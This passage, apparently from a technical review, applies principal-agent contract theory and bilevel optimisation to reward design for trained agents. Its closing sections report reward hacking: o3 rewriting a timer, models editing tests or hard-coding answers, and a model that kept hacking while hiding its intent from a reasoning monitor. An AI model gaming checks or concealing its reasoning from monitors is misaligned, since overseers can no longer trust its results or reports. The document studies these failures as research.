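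The designer can then improve x by gradient steps. For a large network, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is expensive to invert.

A more basic problem is that the formula describes only the agent's current peak. In the exponential example, the agent earns a bonus b for any output above 2.5. At b = 4.87 its utility has a local peak at an effort of 1, where the formula gives da/db = 0.41. Raising the bonus by 0.1 should therefore raise effort by about 0.04 for a learner already at that peak. But an agent that finds its best action gives up at b = 4.87 and keeps giving up until the bonus reaches 5.77, when its effort jumps to 1.25.

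### Ruling out false peaks

One remedy is to change the agent's objective so that it has a single best policy. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) does this with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. With a finite number of actions, the bonus is the same as a KL penalty towards a reference policy that chooses uniformly at random. The bonus also makes the best policy differentiable with respect to the designer's parameters.

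*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses the explicit formula for this policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the expected future reward after the action and τ is the weight on entropy. Differentiating the formula avoids computing the Hessian. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier method, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples instead of eight. If the network cannot represent the formula exactly, the designer's gradient has an error that more samples do not remove.

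They also compare the assumptions of six earlier methods. Four require a finite number of states and actions, one requires the agent to have a unique best policy, and one requires every local maximum of the designer's objective to be a global maximum.

The same difficulty arises when a designer sets the rules of a game for several agents. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, observe that existing gradient methods assume a unique equilibrium, whether they use the formula for dθ/dx or differentiate through every step of the agents' learning. Among the approximate equilibria in which a coordinator recommends actions to the agents, their method selects the one with the highest entropy. This equilibrium is unique and has a derivative almost everywhere, but the designer still has to assume that the agents will play it.

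The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality is an alternative to uniqueness. It requires a positive constant κ such that

‖∇J‖² ≥ κ(J* − J)

for every policy, where J* is the most the agent can get. Wherever the slope is zero, the shortfall J* − J must then be zero too, so every stationary point is a global maximum. The inequality therefore assumes away the very problem that makes the first-order approach fail. It is false in the exponential example, where the bonus of 4.87 gives a slope of zero at an effort of 1 and a shortfall of 0.1.

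*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) states such an inequality for policies that have a separate parameter for each action in each state. But if action probabilities are proportional to exponentials of the parameters, no single κ works for every policy. Suppose a model almost always gives an answer worth 0.9 when the best answer is worth 1. Its gradient is close to zero, but its shortfall is close to 0.1. Small gradients also slowed Huang and colleagues' training runs.

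### Optimising the result of a training run

A designer can avoid these assumptions by considering the policy that her training algorithm will return instead of the agent's best response to a reward. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, define her objective as the average of F over the policies that a fixed, randomised algorithm produces. This average exists even if the agent has many best policies.

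They calculate its gradient by replacing each reward during training with a random one that has the same mean. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 62.5 per cent and −2 otherwise. Changing the designer's parameters then changes only the probabilities of the two values. Once the random values in a training run are fixed, the policy it returns is also fixed.

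The designer can therefore treat the whole training run as one random output. She multiplies the result of each run by the run's score, as a policy-gradient method does with a single answer. She then adds any direct effect of her parameters on F and averages over runs, without having to differentiate through the training steps.

This takes many samples, because each random reward adds noise and a long run contains many such rewards. If the designer wants the same accuracy ε for the agent's policy and for her own gradient, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε takes about 256 times as many. She is guaranteed to approach a point where her objective has zero slope, but it may not be the best point.

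Such an objective generally measures the response the agent actually learns in training, which may differ from its global best response. With a local learner, the bonus of 4.87 could therefore look like a good scheme but fail when a later training algorithm searches more widely. Saxena and Aggarwal reduce this risk by also proving that their algorithm returns a nearly optimal policy, up to an error that depends on what the network can represent.

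### One inequality for every alternative

The global incentive constraint can also be written as a single inequality,

J(θ, x) ≥ V(x),

where V(x) is the most the agent can get under reward x. This value-function constraint needs no assumption about curvature, but to find V(x) the designer has to solve the agent's problem globally. V can also have kinks where the agent's best action jumps. No policy can get more than V(x), so the constraint never holds with room to spare. As Bai and colleagues explain, the usual argument for Lagrange multipliers then always breaks down.

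*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) replaces the constraint with a penalty proportional to the shortfall V(x) − J(θ, x). If the set of policies contains every mixture of its members, every local maximum of the agent's objective is a global maximum, and solving the penalised problem recovers solutions of the original one. Policies that store action probabilities in a table meet this condition, but neural networks of fixed size generally don't.

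Wei and colleagues apply the value-function constraint to a problem in which a designer makes non-negative payments to several agents. Their algorithm compares each agent's current policy with its best response to the current payments, then adjusts payments and policies together. They assume that an indifferent agent does what the designer prefers, and they prove only that the algorithm converges to a stationary point of the designer's problem.

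That point can be a poor one even if every agent responds optimally. In one of their examples, two agents each head for their own goal, and the designer wants each to visit the other's. One visit is worth 5 to her and two are worth 6. Redirecting the first agent takes a payment of 1, and redirecting the second takes 2. Her best plan is to redirect only the first, for a net gain of 4. But a small payment changes nobody's behaviour, so a designer who starts at zero and adjusts payments in small steps will stay at zero and gain nothing.

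Adding randomness to the agents' choices smooths these jumps but hardly helps the designer find them. At the paper's level of randomness, a payment of 1.1 redirects the first agent 88 per cent of the time, while a payment of 0.5 redirects it about once in 22,000 attempts. In a larger test with two robots on a grid, the designer's net result was 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on the robots' initial policies.

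### Using the local condition on one side only

Bai and colleagues' directional first-order approach keeps the zero-slope condition but uses it only where it matches the agent's true choice. In Mirrlees's two-hill example, where the agent's choice jumps as x rises past 1, they add the limits x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5. Within these limits, the zero-slope curve coincides with the agent's best choice, and the principal's best point on the curve is the true solution.

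The method requires the zero-slope equation to have exactly one solution near the agent's action for each nearby x. It also requires that one of the agent's best actions stays near its current action as x moves in the chosen direction. If the agent is indifferent between several actions, one way to check the second requirement is to see whether the move favours the intended action over the others. In Mirrlees's example, lowering x from 1 reduces the agent's payoff at a rate of 0.998 on the wrong hill and only 0.022 on the hill the principal wants, so the agent stays on the latter.

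To choose these limits, the designer must know roughly where the solution is and which other actions tempt the agent. Bai and colleagues also derive Lagrange-multiplier conditions that the solution must satisfy, but these require a direction in which the principal's cost has zero slope. Mirrlees's example has no such direction, because lowering x raises the principal's cost at a rate of about 2. The directional approach is therefore better for analysing a suspected solution than for finding one.

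### Adding the best deviation as a constraint

Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm needs no advance knowledge of which actions will tempt the agent. It has four steps:

1. Solve the relaxed problem.
2. Search the whole range of actions for the agent's best response, â.
3. If â gives the agent more than a₀ does, by more than a small tolerance, add the constraint U(w, a₀) ≥ U(w, â).
4. Solve the problem again and return to step 2.

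Programmers call this an active-set method because it keeps a short list of the constraints that seem to matter. Each new constraint adds one term to the formula for pay:

1/u′(w₀ + w(y)) = λ + μs(y) + Σ μ̂ᵢ[1 − f(y|âᵢ)/f(y|a₀)].

As before, the scheme pays zero where the formula would give a negative payment. Here μ̂ᵢ is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint against âᵢ. The new term reduces pay for outputs that are more likely under âᵢ than under the intended action. Chade and Swinkels' correction for a safe project has the same form.

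In the running example with a reservation wage of zero, the agent would do better under the relaxed scheme by cutting its effort from the intended $100,000 to about $16,000. An output of $58,000 is equally likely at both effort levels, so the new term is zero there. An output of $20,000 is 3.6 times as likely at the low effort, so the term is −2.6μ̂. At an output of $100,000, the term is +0.76μ̂.

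Each solution took 3 to 14 milliseconds in Azevedo and Wolff's benchmarks. The algorithm often stops after the first round because the first-order approach is valid. When it is not, the program has to find only a few multipliers, because the formula gives pay at every output once they are known. In 2004, Edward Simpson Prescott reported that it took 51 minutes to solve a Gaussian problem with 100 actions and 50 outputs, in which the principal also chose the action. Azevedo and Wolff solve similar problems in 93 to 356 milliseconds, though part of the improvement comes from faster computers.

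The algorithm may never stop, because it searches a continuous range of actions and could keep finding slightly different deviations. Restricting the search to a finite grid of actions avoids this. As a fallback, Azevedo and Wolff use a general convex solver that divides both actions and outputs into grids and chooses the agent's utility at every output. This takes 230 to 240 milliseconds and is guaranteed to find the best scheme for the grid, but the payments it finds are unreliable at outputs that almost never occur.

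### Finding the hardest constraint directly

Mirrlees had already proposed adding such constraints in the 1970s, but gave no general way to choose them. Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, choose a single alternative action by optimisation. For each intended action a, they look for the alternative â whose constraint reduces the principal's profit the most:

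max over a, min over â, max over w of the principal's profit,

subject to U(w, a) ≥ b and U(w, a) ≥ U(w, â). They call this a sandwich because the minimisation lies between two maximisations.

In the real problem, the agent chooses its alternative after seeing the scheme. Here the principal tailors the scheme to a known alternative, which could give her an advantage. Ke and Ryan prove that this advantage disappears if b equals the agent's utility in the true solution. When the agent gets more than its reservation utility, b is unknown, so they find it with a further one-dimensional search. They assume that the agent is risk-averse, that the score rises with output and that an optimal scheme exists.

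In one of their examples, output is exponentially distributed with a mean equal to the agent's effort a, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. The agent's utility from a payment w is 2√w, its effort cost is 1 − (a − 0.5)², and its reservation utility is zero. The marginal cost of effort is zero at a = 0.5, so a flat wage of 0.25 satisfies the local condition there. The first-order approach selects this wage, but the agent then chooses an effort of 0.1. Azevedo and Wolff's theorem does not cover this example because the effort cost is concave.

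We can still apply their active-set method to it by hand. The intended effort is the highest one available, so the local condition requires only that the agent's utility is not decreasing in effort at that point.

| Scheme | Expected payment | Agent's best response | Gain over the intended effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local condition only | 0.2500 | 0.10 | 0.160 |
| Constraint against 0.10 added | 0.2536 | 0.165 | 0.008 |
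| Ke and Ryan's solution | 0.2539 | Tie between 0.146 and 0.5 | 0 |

The first added constraint removes 95 per cent of the agent's gain from deviating, but the most tempting deviation then moves from 0.10 to 0.165. Ke and Ryan's method goes directly to 0.146, the alternative action that is most expensive to rule out. Preventing the agent from shirking costs only 1.6 per cent more than the flat wage. The final scheme pays 0.12 for an output of zero and approaches 0.32 for very high outputs.

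Square-root utility keeps the algebra simple here. Azevedo and Wolff consider Ke and Ryan's method effective in such special cases, but their own easier to apply to other utility functions and distributions. The active-set method also gives a lower bound on the true minimum cost before it finishes, because each round omits some constraints.

### Repairing a scheme that almost works

When a search stops at a tolerance, the agent may still gain slightly by deviating. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to limit the harm this can do to the principal.

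The agent takes hidden actions over H steps, and the principal pays according to the states it reaches. The principal can do better if payments depend on the whole path, because she can then threaten to withhold later pay if the agent ignores a recommended action. To avoid storing every path, the algorithm keeps one number, the utility promised to the agent from that point on. Rounding this number makes the calculation fast, but the resulting scheme is only approximately incentive-compatible, because the agent might gain up to ε by ignoring a recommendation.

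The repair is to mix a small share of the principal's own reward r into each payment p:

p′ = (1 − √ε)p + √ε r.

The one-step case shows why this works. Under the old scheme, the agent could gain at most ε by switching actions. Under the new one, it also bears a share √ε of any change in the principal's profit. If switching reduced that profit by more than √ε, the agent would lose more than √ε × √ε = ε, which would outweigh its gain. Giving the agent this share reduces the principal's profit by at most another √ε when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over H steps, the principal's total loss is at most (H + 1)√ε.

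This bound can be large. With ten steps and ε = 0.01, it is 1.1 out of a possible total reward of 10. To reduce it to 0.1, ε would have to be about 0.00008. The repair also limits the principal's loss of profit but doesn't ensure that the agent takes the action she intended. If the agent chooses a different action, the last stages of the algorithm update the recommendations and promises to match.

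The repair works in the exponential example, although the theorem does not cover it because its outputs have no upper limit. Under the bonus of 4.87, the agent gains 0.1 by giving up, so ε is 0.1 and √ε is about 0.32. If the principal values output at face value, the repaired scheme pays 32 per cent of output plus 68 per cent of the original bonus. The agent's utility then has a single peak, at the intended effort of 1. The expected payment rises from 0.4 to 0.59, while any scheme that works must pay at least 0.5. A share of output of about 20 per cent would have been enough, with an expected payment of 0.52.

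To use this method in training, the designer must be able to measure what she values. If the reward function omits something important, such as the vase in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, mixing in more of the same reward does not correct the omission.

### Searching for deviations by retraining

An economist with a one-dimensional model can check every level of effort on a fine grid, but a network has too many parameter settings for that, so a designer can search by training agents instead. An active-set procedure for a trained policy would start with a reward that makes the intended policy locally optimal. The designer would then train more copies of the agent on the same reward from different starting points and compare their utility, including any token cost or KL penalty, with that of the intended policy.

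The starting points should differ in behaviour as well as in random seed. Useful ones include a policy that gives vague answers, one that stops early and one that can already exploit the grader. If the agent can decline the task, the designer should also test declining, both at the start and after a bad result. Openly declining has a known reward, so she can often calculate its value without training.

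When a copy does better than the intended policy, Azevedo and Wolff's formula suggests subtracting from the reward an amount that grows with f(y|â)/f(y|a₀), the ratio of an output's probability under the deviating policy to its probability under the intended one. Language models assign a probability to any text, so the designer can compute this ratio directly. The ratio can become extreme for long answers. An average difference of 0.1 in log-probability per token gives a ratio of about 5 × 10²¹ over 500 tokens, so in practice she would have to limit the amount she subtracts.

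She would then adjust the rest of the reward to keep the intended policy locally optimal, and train new copies. She can seldom be sure after one correction, because the agent may move to a nearby deviation, as it did from 0.10 to 0.165 in Ke and Ryan's example. If a deviation produces the same graded outputs as honest work with the same frequencies, the ratio is 1 for every output, and no correction based on those outputs can discourage it. The designer then needs a better way to observe the agent's work.

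A reward scheme fails if any deviation beats the intended policy, but a search that finds no such deviation doesn't prove that the scheme works. With the bonus of 4.87, for example, a designer who tried only small-step learners that start at an effort above 0.70 would not discover that the agent does better by giving up. If 1 per cent of possible starting points lead to a deviation, a search from 300 random starts has a 5 per cent chance of missing it.

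With a KL penalty, the designer can supplement the search with an upper bound. No policy's utility can exceed β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's outputs, so no deviation can gain more than the difference between β log Z and the trained policy's utility. But estimating Z by sampling is unreliable if rare outputs earn very high rewards. In the earlier example, where a good answer earns 16 but appears once in a million attempts, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss that answer and put the bound at zero, although its true value is 2.3.

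Searching by retraining also covers only what the test agents can learn within the training budget, so the designer would have to repeat the search whenever she used the same reward to train a more capable model.

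## What have experiments with trained agents found?

No known experiment raises a trained agent's reservation utility and tests whether a reward scheme designed with the local condition still deters distant deviations. The evidence is therefore indirect. Experiments that train agents under contracts show how learners respond to payments and to the option of refusing. Reports of reward hacking show how often trained models switch from the intended behaviour to something very different.

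Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, come closest to the set-up needed to test this. They simulate a risk-averse agent that learns about its environment from the last few periods and can accept or reject a contract paying it a share of its output. But they fix its reservation utility at zero and ensure it always accepts. Raising the reservation utility would not have tested the first-order approach, because when pay is a fixed share of output, this agent's utility is concave in effort and so has a single peak whatever its reservation utility.

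*Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (Galanti, Bookseller and Ray, 2025) uses the zero-slope condition to design contracts but imposes no participation constraint. Its simulated agent learns by small gradient steps, so it would not find a better action far from its current one.

### A learned jump between two language models

Sreenivas and Larson trained an agent that does make a non-local switch. As before, it receives a share of the value of its answers and pays for tokens, but it also chooses between a cheap language model and a more capable, more expensive one. It learned with LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that tries different options and estimates the payoff of each. Each option combined a model with one of 21 token budgets. Training lasted 2,000 rounds of 16 questions. The agent had no separate option to refuse.

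In theory, the agent should switch models abruptly once its share passes a threshold. The trained agent did so at roughly the predicted point on both MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects).

| Models and test | Predicted threshold share | Learned threshold share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B or 3B, MATH | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B or 7B, MATH | 0.731 | 0.817 |
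| Gemma E2B or E4B, MATH | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B or 3B, MMLU-Pro | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B or 7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.309 | 0.286 |

The fitted curves for the two Llama models on MATH also show how a purely local design would go wrong. If the principal wants the agent to use the larger model, but checks only that it has no reason to adjust its token budget slightly, her best offer appears to be a share of about 23 per cent. This should give her a payoff of 49, measured in percentage points of accuracy. But at that share the agent does better by switching to the smaller model, and she gets only 35. The best offer that keeps the agent on the larger model is the threshold share of 37 per cent, which gives her 45.

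In this example, a high enough outside option would correct the design. With the larger model, the agent's payoff is 4.6 at a share of 23 per cent and about 14 at the threshold. If the agent could get 14 elsewhere, the principal would have to offer at least the threshold share to satisfy the participation constraint, and the agent would then choose the larger model.

Because the principal has not fixed the token budget, a larger share makes the agent use more tokens, which raises the value of the output. The principal would therefore rather increase the share than add a fixed payment, even though the agent is risk-neutral and so Azevedo and Wolff's mechanism does not apply. Sreenivas and Larson did not test this prediction, because they kept the outside option constant.

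The gap between predicted and learned thresholds can also leave the principal worse off. In theory, an offer of 38 per cent should be just enough to make the agent use the larger Llama model on MATH, but the trained agent would still have used the smaller one, leaving the principal with about 29 instead of 44.

### When the agent's response is only approximately optimal

This fragility is common, because the smallest payment that induces an action usually leaves the agent indifferent between that action and another. Ivanov and colleagues give an example in which the agent can work at a cost of 0.8 or idle at no cost. Working produces a good outcome 90 per cent of the time, and idling does so 10 per cent of the time. A good outcome is worth 1.56 to the principal.

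With only one round, the smallest payment that induces work is 1 for a good outcome. The agent then gets 0.1 whether it works or idles, and the principal gets 0.5. But if the agent's disutility from work is actually 0.82, it idles, and the principal's payoff drops to 0.06.

Their remedy, called nudging, is to make the agent prefer the recommended action by a margin. If each action's estimated value may be off by up to E, the difference between two values may be off by up to 2E, so a margin of 2E is enough. In the example, a payment of 1.05 protects against errors of up to 0.02 in each value and reduces the principal's payoff by 0.045. The margin costs more when actions lead to similar outcomes, because the principal must raise the payment by more to create the same difference in value.

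Ivanov and colleagues tested how much such errors matter in random decision trees with 1,023 states. The principal and the agent both learned with deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-run value of each action. Payments depended on outcomes, and a linear program found the cheapest payment that made the recommended action better than the alternative. The agent had no separate option to refuse, but one of its two actions always had zero cost.

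Once training was finished, the researchers replaced the learned agent with one that calculated its exact best response. The principal's payoff was within 1 to 2 per cent of the optimum even without nudging, although she had recommended the optimal action in only about 90 per cent of states. They suggest that her wrong recommendations were mostly in states that the agent rarely reached or that mattered little.

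They also used a harder environment, the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for any other, so their combined reward is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal recommends moves and pays for compliance. To keep the calculation manageable, she considers only the deviation in which an agent ignores her recommendations for the whole game. This deviation is far from full compliance, but many others lie between the two.

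Ivanov and colleagues tested the finished scheme by training new agents on it from scratch. These agents followed the recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states, and their total reward stayed close to the maximum. Payments were just over 30 per cent of that total. The agents occasionally found policies that earned slightly more than full compliance, but on average they earned about the same. A simpler scheme that spent the same amount by paying a constant proportion of rewards did much worse.

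This is encouraging evidence that a scheme designed against one distant deviation can still work after agents are retrained, but on a smaller grid the scheme needed a form of nudging to perform well. The game also doesn't test the problem that caused the failures at low reservation utilities. There, an idle agent could be paid for a lucky result, which can't happen here because the principal sees the agents' moves.

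### Why shaping under a budget is hard

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that choosing the best bonuses under a fixed budget is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In their proof, the agent lands at random in one of several places, each with a detour the principal wants it to take. The principal must offer a bonus that makes up for all the reward the agent loses by taking the detour, since the agent won't take it for less.

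Suppose her budget is 10, and three equally likely detours cost 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 7, 5 and 5 to her. If she first buys the one that gives the most value for money, she gets 7 and has 4 left, too little for another. Buying the other two instead gives her 10. With many detours, she faces the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about choosing which items to fit into a limited space.

They also point out that two almost identical bonus schemes can have very different results. In their first example, described earlier, lowering the bonus from 1 to 0.99 would leave the agent on its favourite path.

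The principal can find approximate solutions if it can overspend slightly. For tree-shaped tasks with random transitions, Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm does at least as well as the optimum for a budget B if it can spend B(1 + α), where α is a small fraction. Its running time grows with 1/α³, so halving α makes it take about eight times as long. For tasks of H steps without randomness, a second algorithm comes within Hε of the optimum if it can exceed the budget by Hε, for any small ε.

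These results assume an agent that always finds its best policy and cannot refuse. They are therefore about how hard it is for the designer to choose which behaviour to reward, and give no evidence of how a trained agent searches for a policy.

### Agents that can reject the contract

In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) gave agents an explicit option to refuse the principal's offer. At each step, the principal offers every agent the same share of the reward that agent collects. An agent that accepts gets its share minus a fixed cost, and one that rejects gets zero. The agents differ in a hidden skill that affects how much they collect. The principal and agents all learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method.

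The experiments used a version of the Coin Game and a small economy called Gather-Trade-Build, in which agents collect resources, trade them and build houses. The table gives the combined final wealth of the principal and two agents, averaged over five runs. For the inequality penalty, the table uses the strength that worked best in each environment.

| What the principal does | Coin Game | Gather-Trade-Build |
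|---|---|---|
| Learns to maximise her own wealth | 3.4 | 134.5 |
| Always offers two thirds | 45.5 | 180.7 |
| Learns to maximise her own wealth minus a penalty for inequality | 45.5 | 306.4 |

The selfish principal hurt herself as well in the Coin Game. The reported totals and the wealth of the poorest party imply that she ended with less than 4 on average, while a principal who always kept a third ended with at least 11. The figure of 306.4 is less reliable, because results varied widely between runs and stronger penalties gave only 152 and 174.

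Tłuczek and colleagues explain that a selfish principal tends to offer shares that barely cover the agents' costs, which leaves them little incentive to explore and improve. The principal must also learn more slowly than the agents, because if she responded only to their current behaviour, she would cut the share to zero before they learned to reject it.

An agent that calculates its best response accepts any offer worth slightly more than its outside option. A learner must first discover that the offer is worth accepting, which is harder when the margin is thin. The collapse in the Coin Game suggests that learners may need more than the participation constraint guarantees. Tłuczek and colleagues kept the value of rejection at zero, so they did not test a better outside option, which would have forced the principal to offer more. Their principal also did not use the local condition, so the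 collapse is not a failure of the first-order approach.

Whether an agent accepts an offer depends on what it believes the offer is worth. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) study an agent with a mistaken model of its environment. The agent can refuse at any step by choosing an action that has no cost and earns no payment. They calculated the agent's responses instead of training it, and compared every available action under the agent's beliefs.

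In 20 random problems with five states, three actions and three steps, the principal on average promised higher payments to a mistaken agent than to a well-informed one, but paid less because the agent overestimated how often it would collect. In Ivanov and colleagues' example, suppose the agent estimates that work succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. At a payment of 1, the agent expects to gain 0.1 and accepts, but on average it loses 0.2. Its acceptance therefore does not show that the contract is worth more to it than its outside option.

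An experiment can also apply the participation constraint to the designer instead of letting agents refuse contracts. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2024) use a game called Clean-up, in which apples stop growing if a river becomes too dirty. Five agents harvest apples, and the designer can recruit up to five more to clean the river, paying them from a tax on the harvest. The agents use a form of Q-learning in which each responds to the average behaviour of each group. They cannot refuse a contract, but the designer discards any that leaves a harvester worse off than before or gives a cleaner a payoff below zero.

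The best contract found has five cleaners and a 4 per cent tax. Each harvester gets about 50, compared with at most 30 without cleaners, so its outside option has no effect on the contract. The cleaners get only 0.28 each, just above their minimum. It would have been natural to vary the outside option here, but Molina Concha and colleagues kept the minimum at zero.

The researchers assumed that the agents would learn their best responses and did not check for profitable deviations. The tax is divided equally among the cleaners however well they work, and the figures imply that each receives at least 2 and loses at least 1.8 to costs. If idling avoided those costs, a cleaner would gain by idling unless the harvest fell by more than about 85 per cent. With four others still cleaning, idling could be a profitable non-local deviation.

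### Reward hacking as a distant deviation

Reward hacking covers two failures. In one, the agent finds a distant action that actually produces more of the output the designer rewards. In the other, the agent corrupts the measurement, so the recorded output no longer matches what it produced.

The global incentive constraint covers the first failure directly, but it covers the second only if the designer includes tampering among the available actions and treats y as the *recorded* output.

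Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave an early example of the first failure. They trained agents of increasing capability on imperfect rewards and found that behaviour sometimes changed abruptly at a certain level of capability. In one traffic simulation, where the reward was average speed, more capable agents learned to hold a car back from joining the motorway so that the traffic already there could keep moving fast. This raised average speed but also increased journey times.

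Language models have since made comparable jumps on tasks that they were not specifically trained to hack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of long research-engineering tasks, including every attempt at one of them. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was only 0.7 per cent. METR suggested that the rates might differ because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 had to make a program run faster but instead corrupted the measurement by rewriting the timer so that it always showed a fast result.

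A single cheating rate can combine two kinds of failure. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. Some models wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. That code does pass the tests, so writing it is a distant action that earns more reward under the scheme. Other models edited the tests, which corrupts the measure.

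These reports show that models make large switches when doing so earns more reward. None of them includes a test of whether honest work was a local peak of the reward, so they don't establish that the local condition would have missed the problem. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3, described earlier, suggest that a model can make such a switch even if training never rewarded the steps in between.

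### Tampering and the outside option

Correcting the reward for one hack can lead to another. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes a model that learned during training to make test programs exit early or skip the tests, so that the grader recorded a pass. Researchers at OpenAI then penalised the model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to hack. With enough of this penalty, the model kept hacking but stopped mentioning it. In active-set terms, the penalty removed one deviation, hacking openly, but left a nearby one, hacking without mentioning it, which looked the same to the monitor as honest work.

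A high outside option does not solve this problem and can make it worse. An agent that can forge the record is in the same position as the manager with a safe project. The higher its reservation wage, the less output it has to record to do better by forging than by working. The principal needs a better measurement or an independent check, because higher pay will not stop the forgery.

Giving models an explicit way to stop may reduce cheating more than a higher reward does. Zhong and colleagues also told models that they could stop and flag an impossible task for a human. On one set of tasks, this reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 from about half of attempts to about a tenth. Of all the experiments here, this comes closest to changing a trained model's outside option, but it changed whether the option existed, not how much it was worth. The instructions may also have had their own effect by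 implying that stopping was acceptable. Because honest success was impossible in these tasks, the result cannot show whether a better outside option would make a model prefer the intended work.
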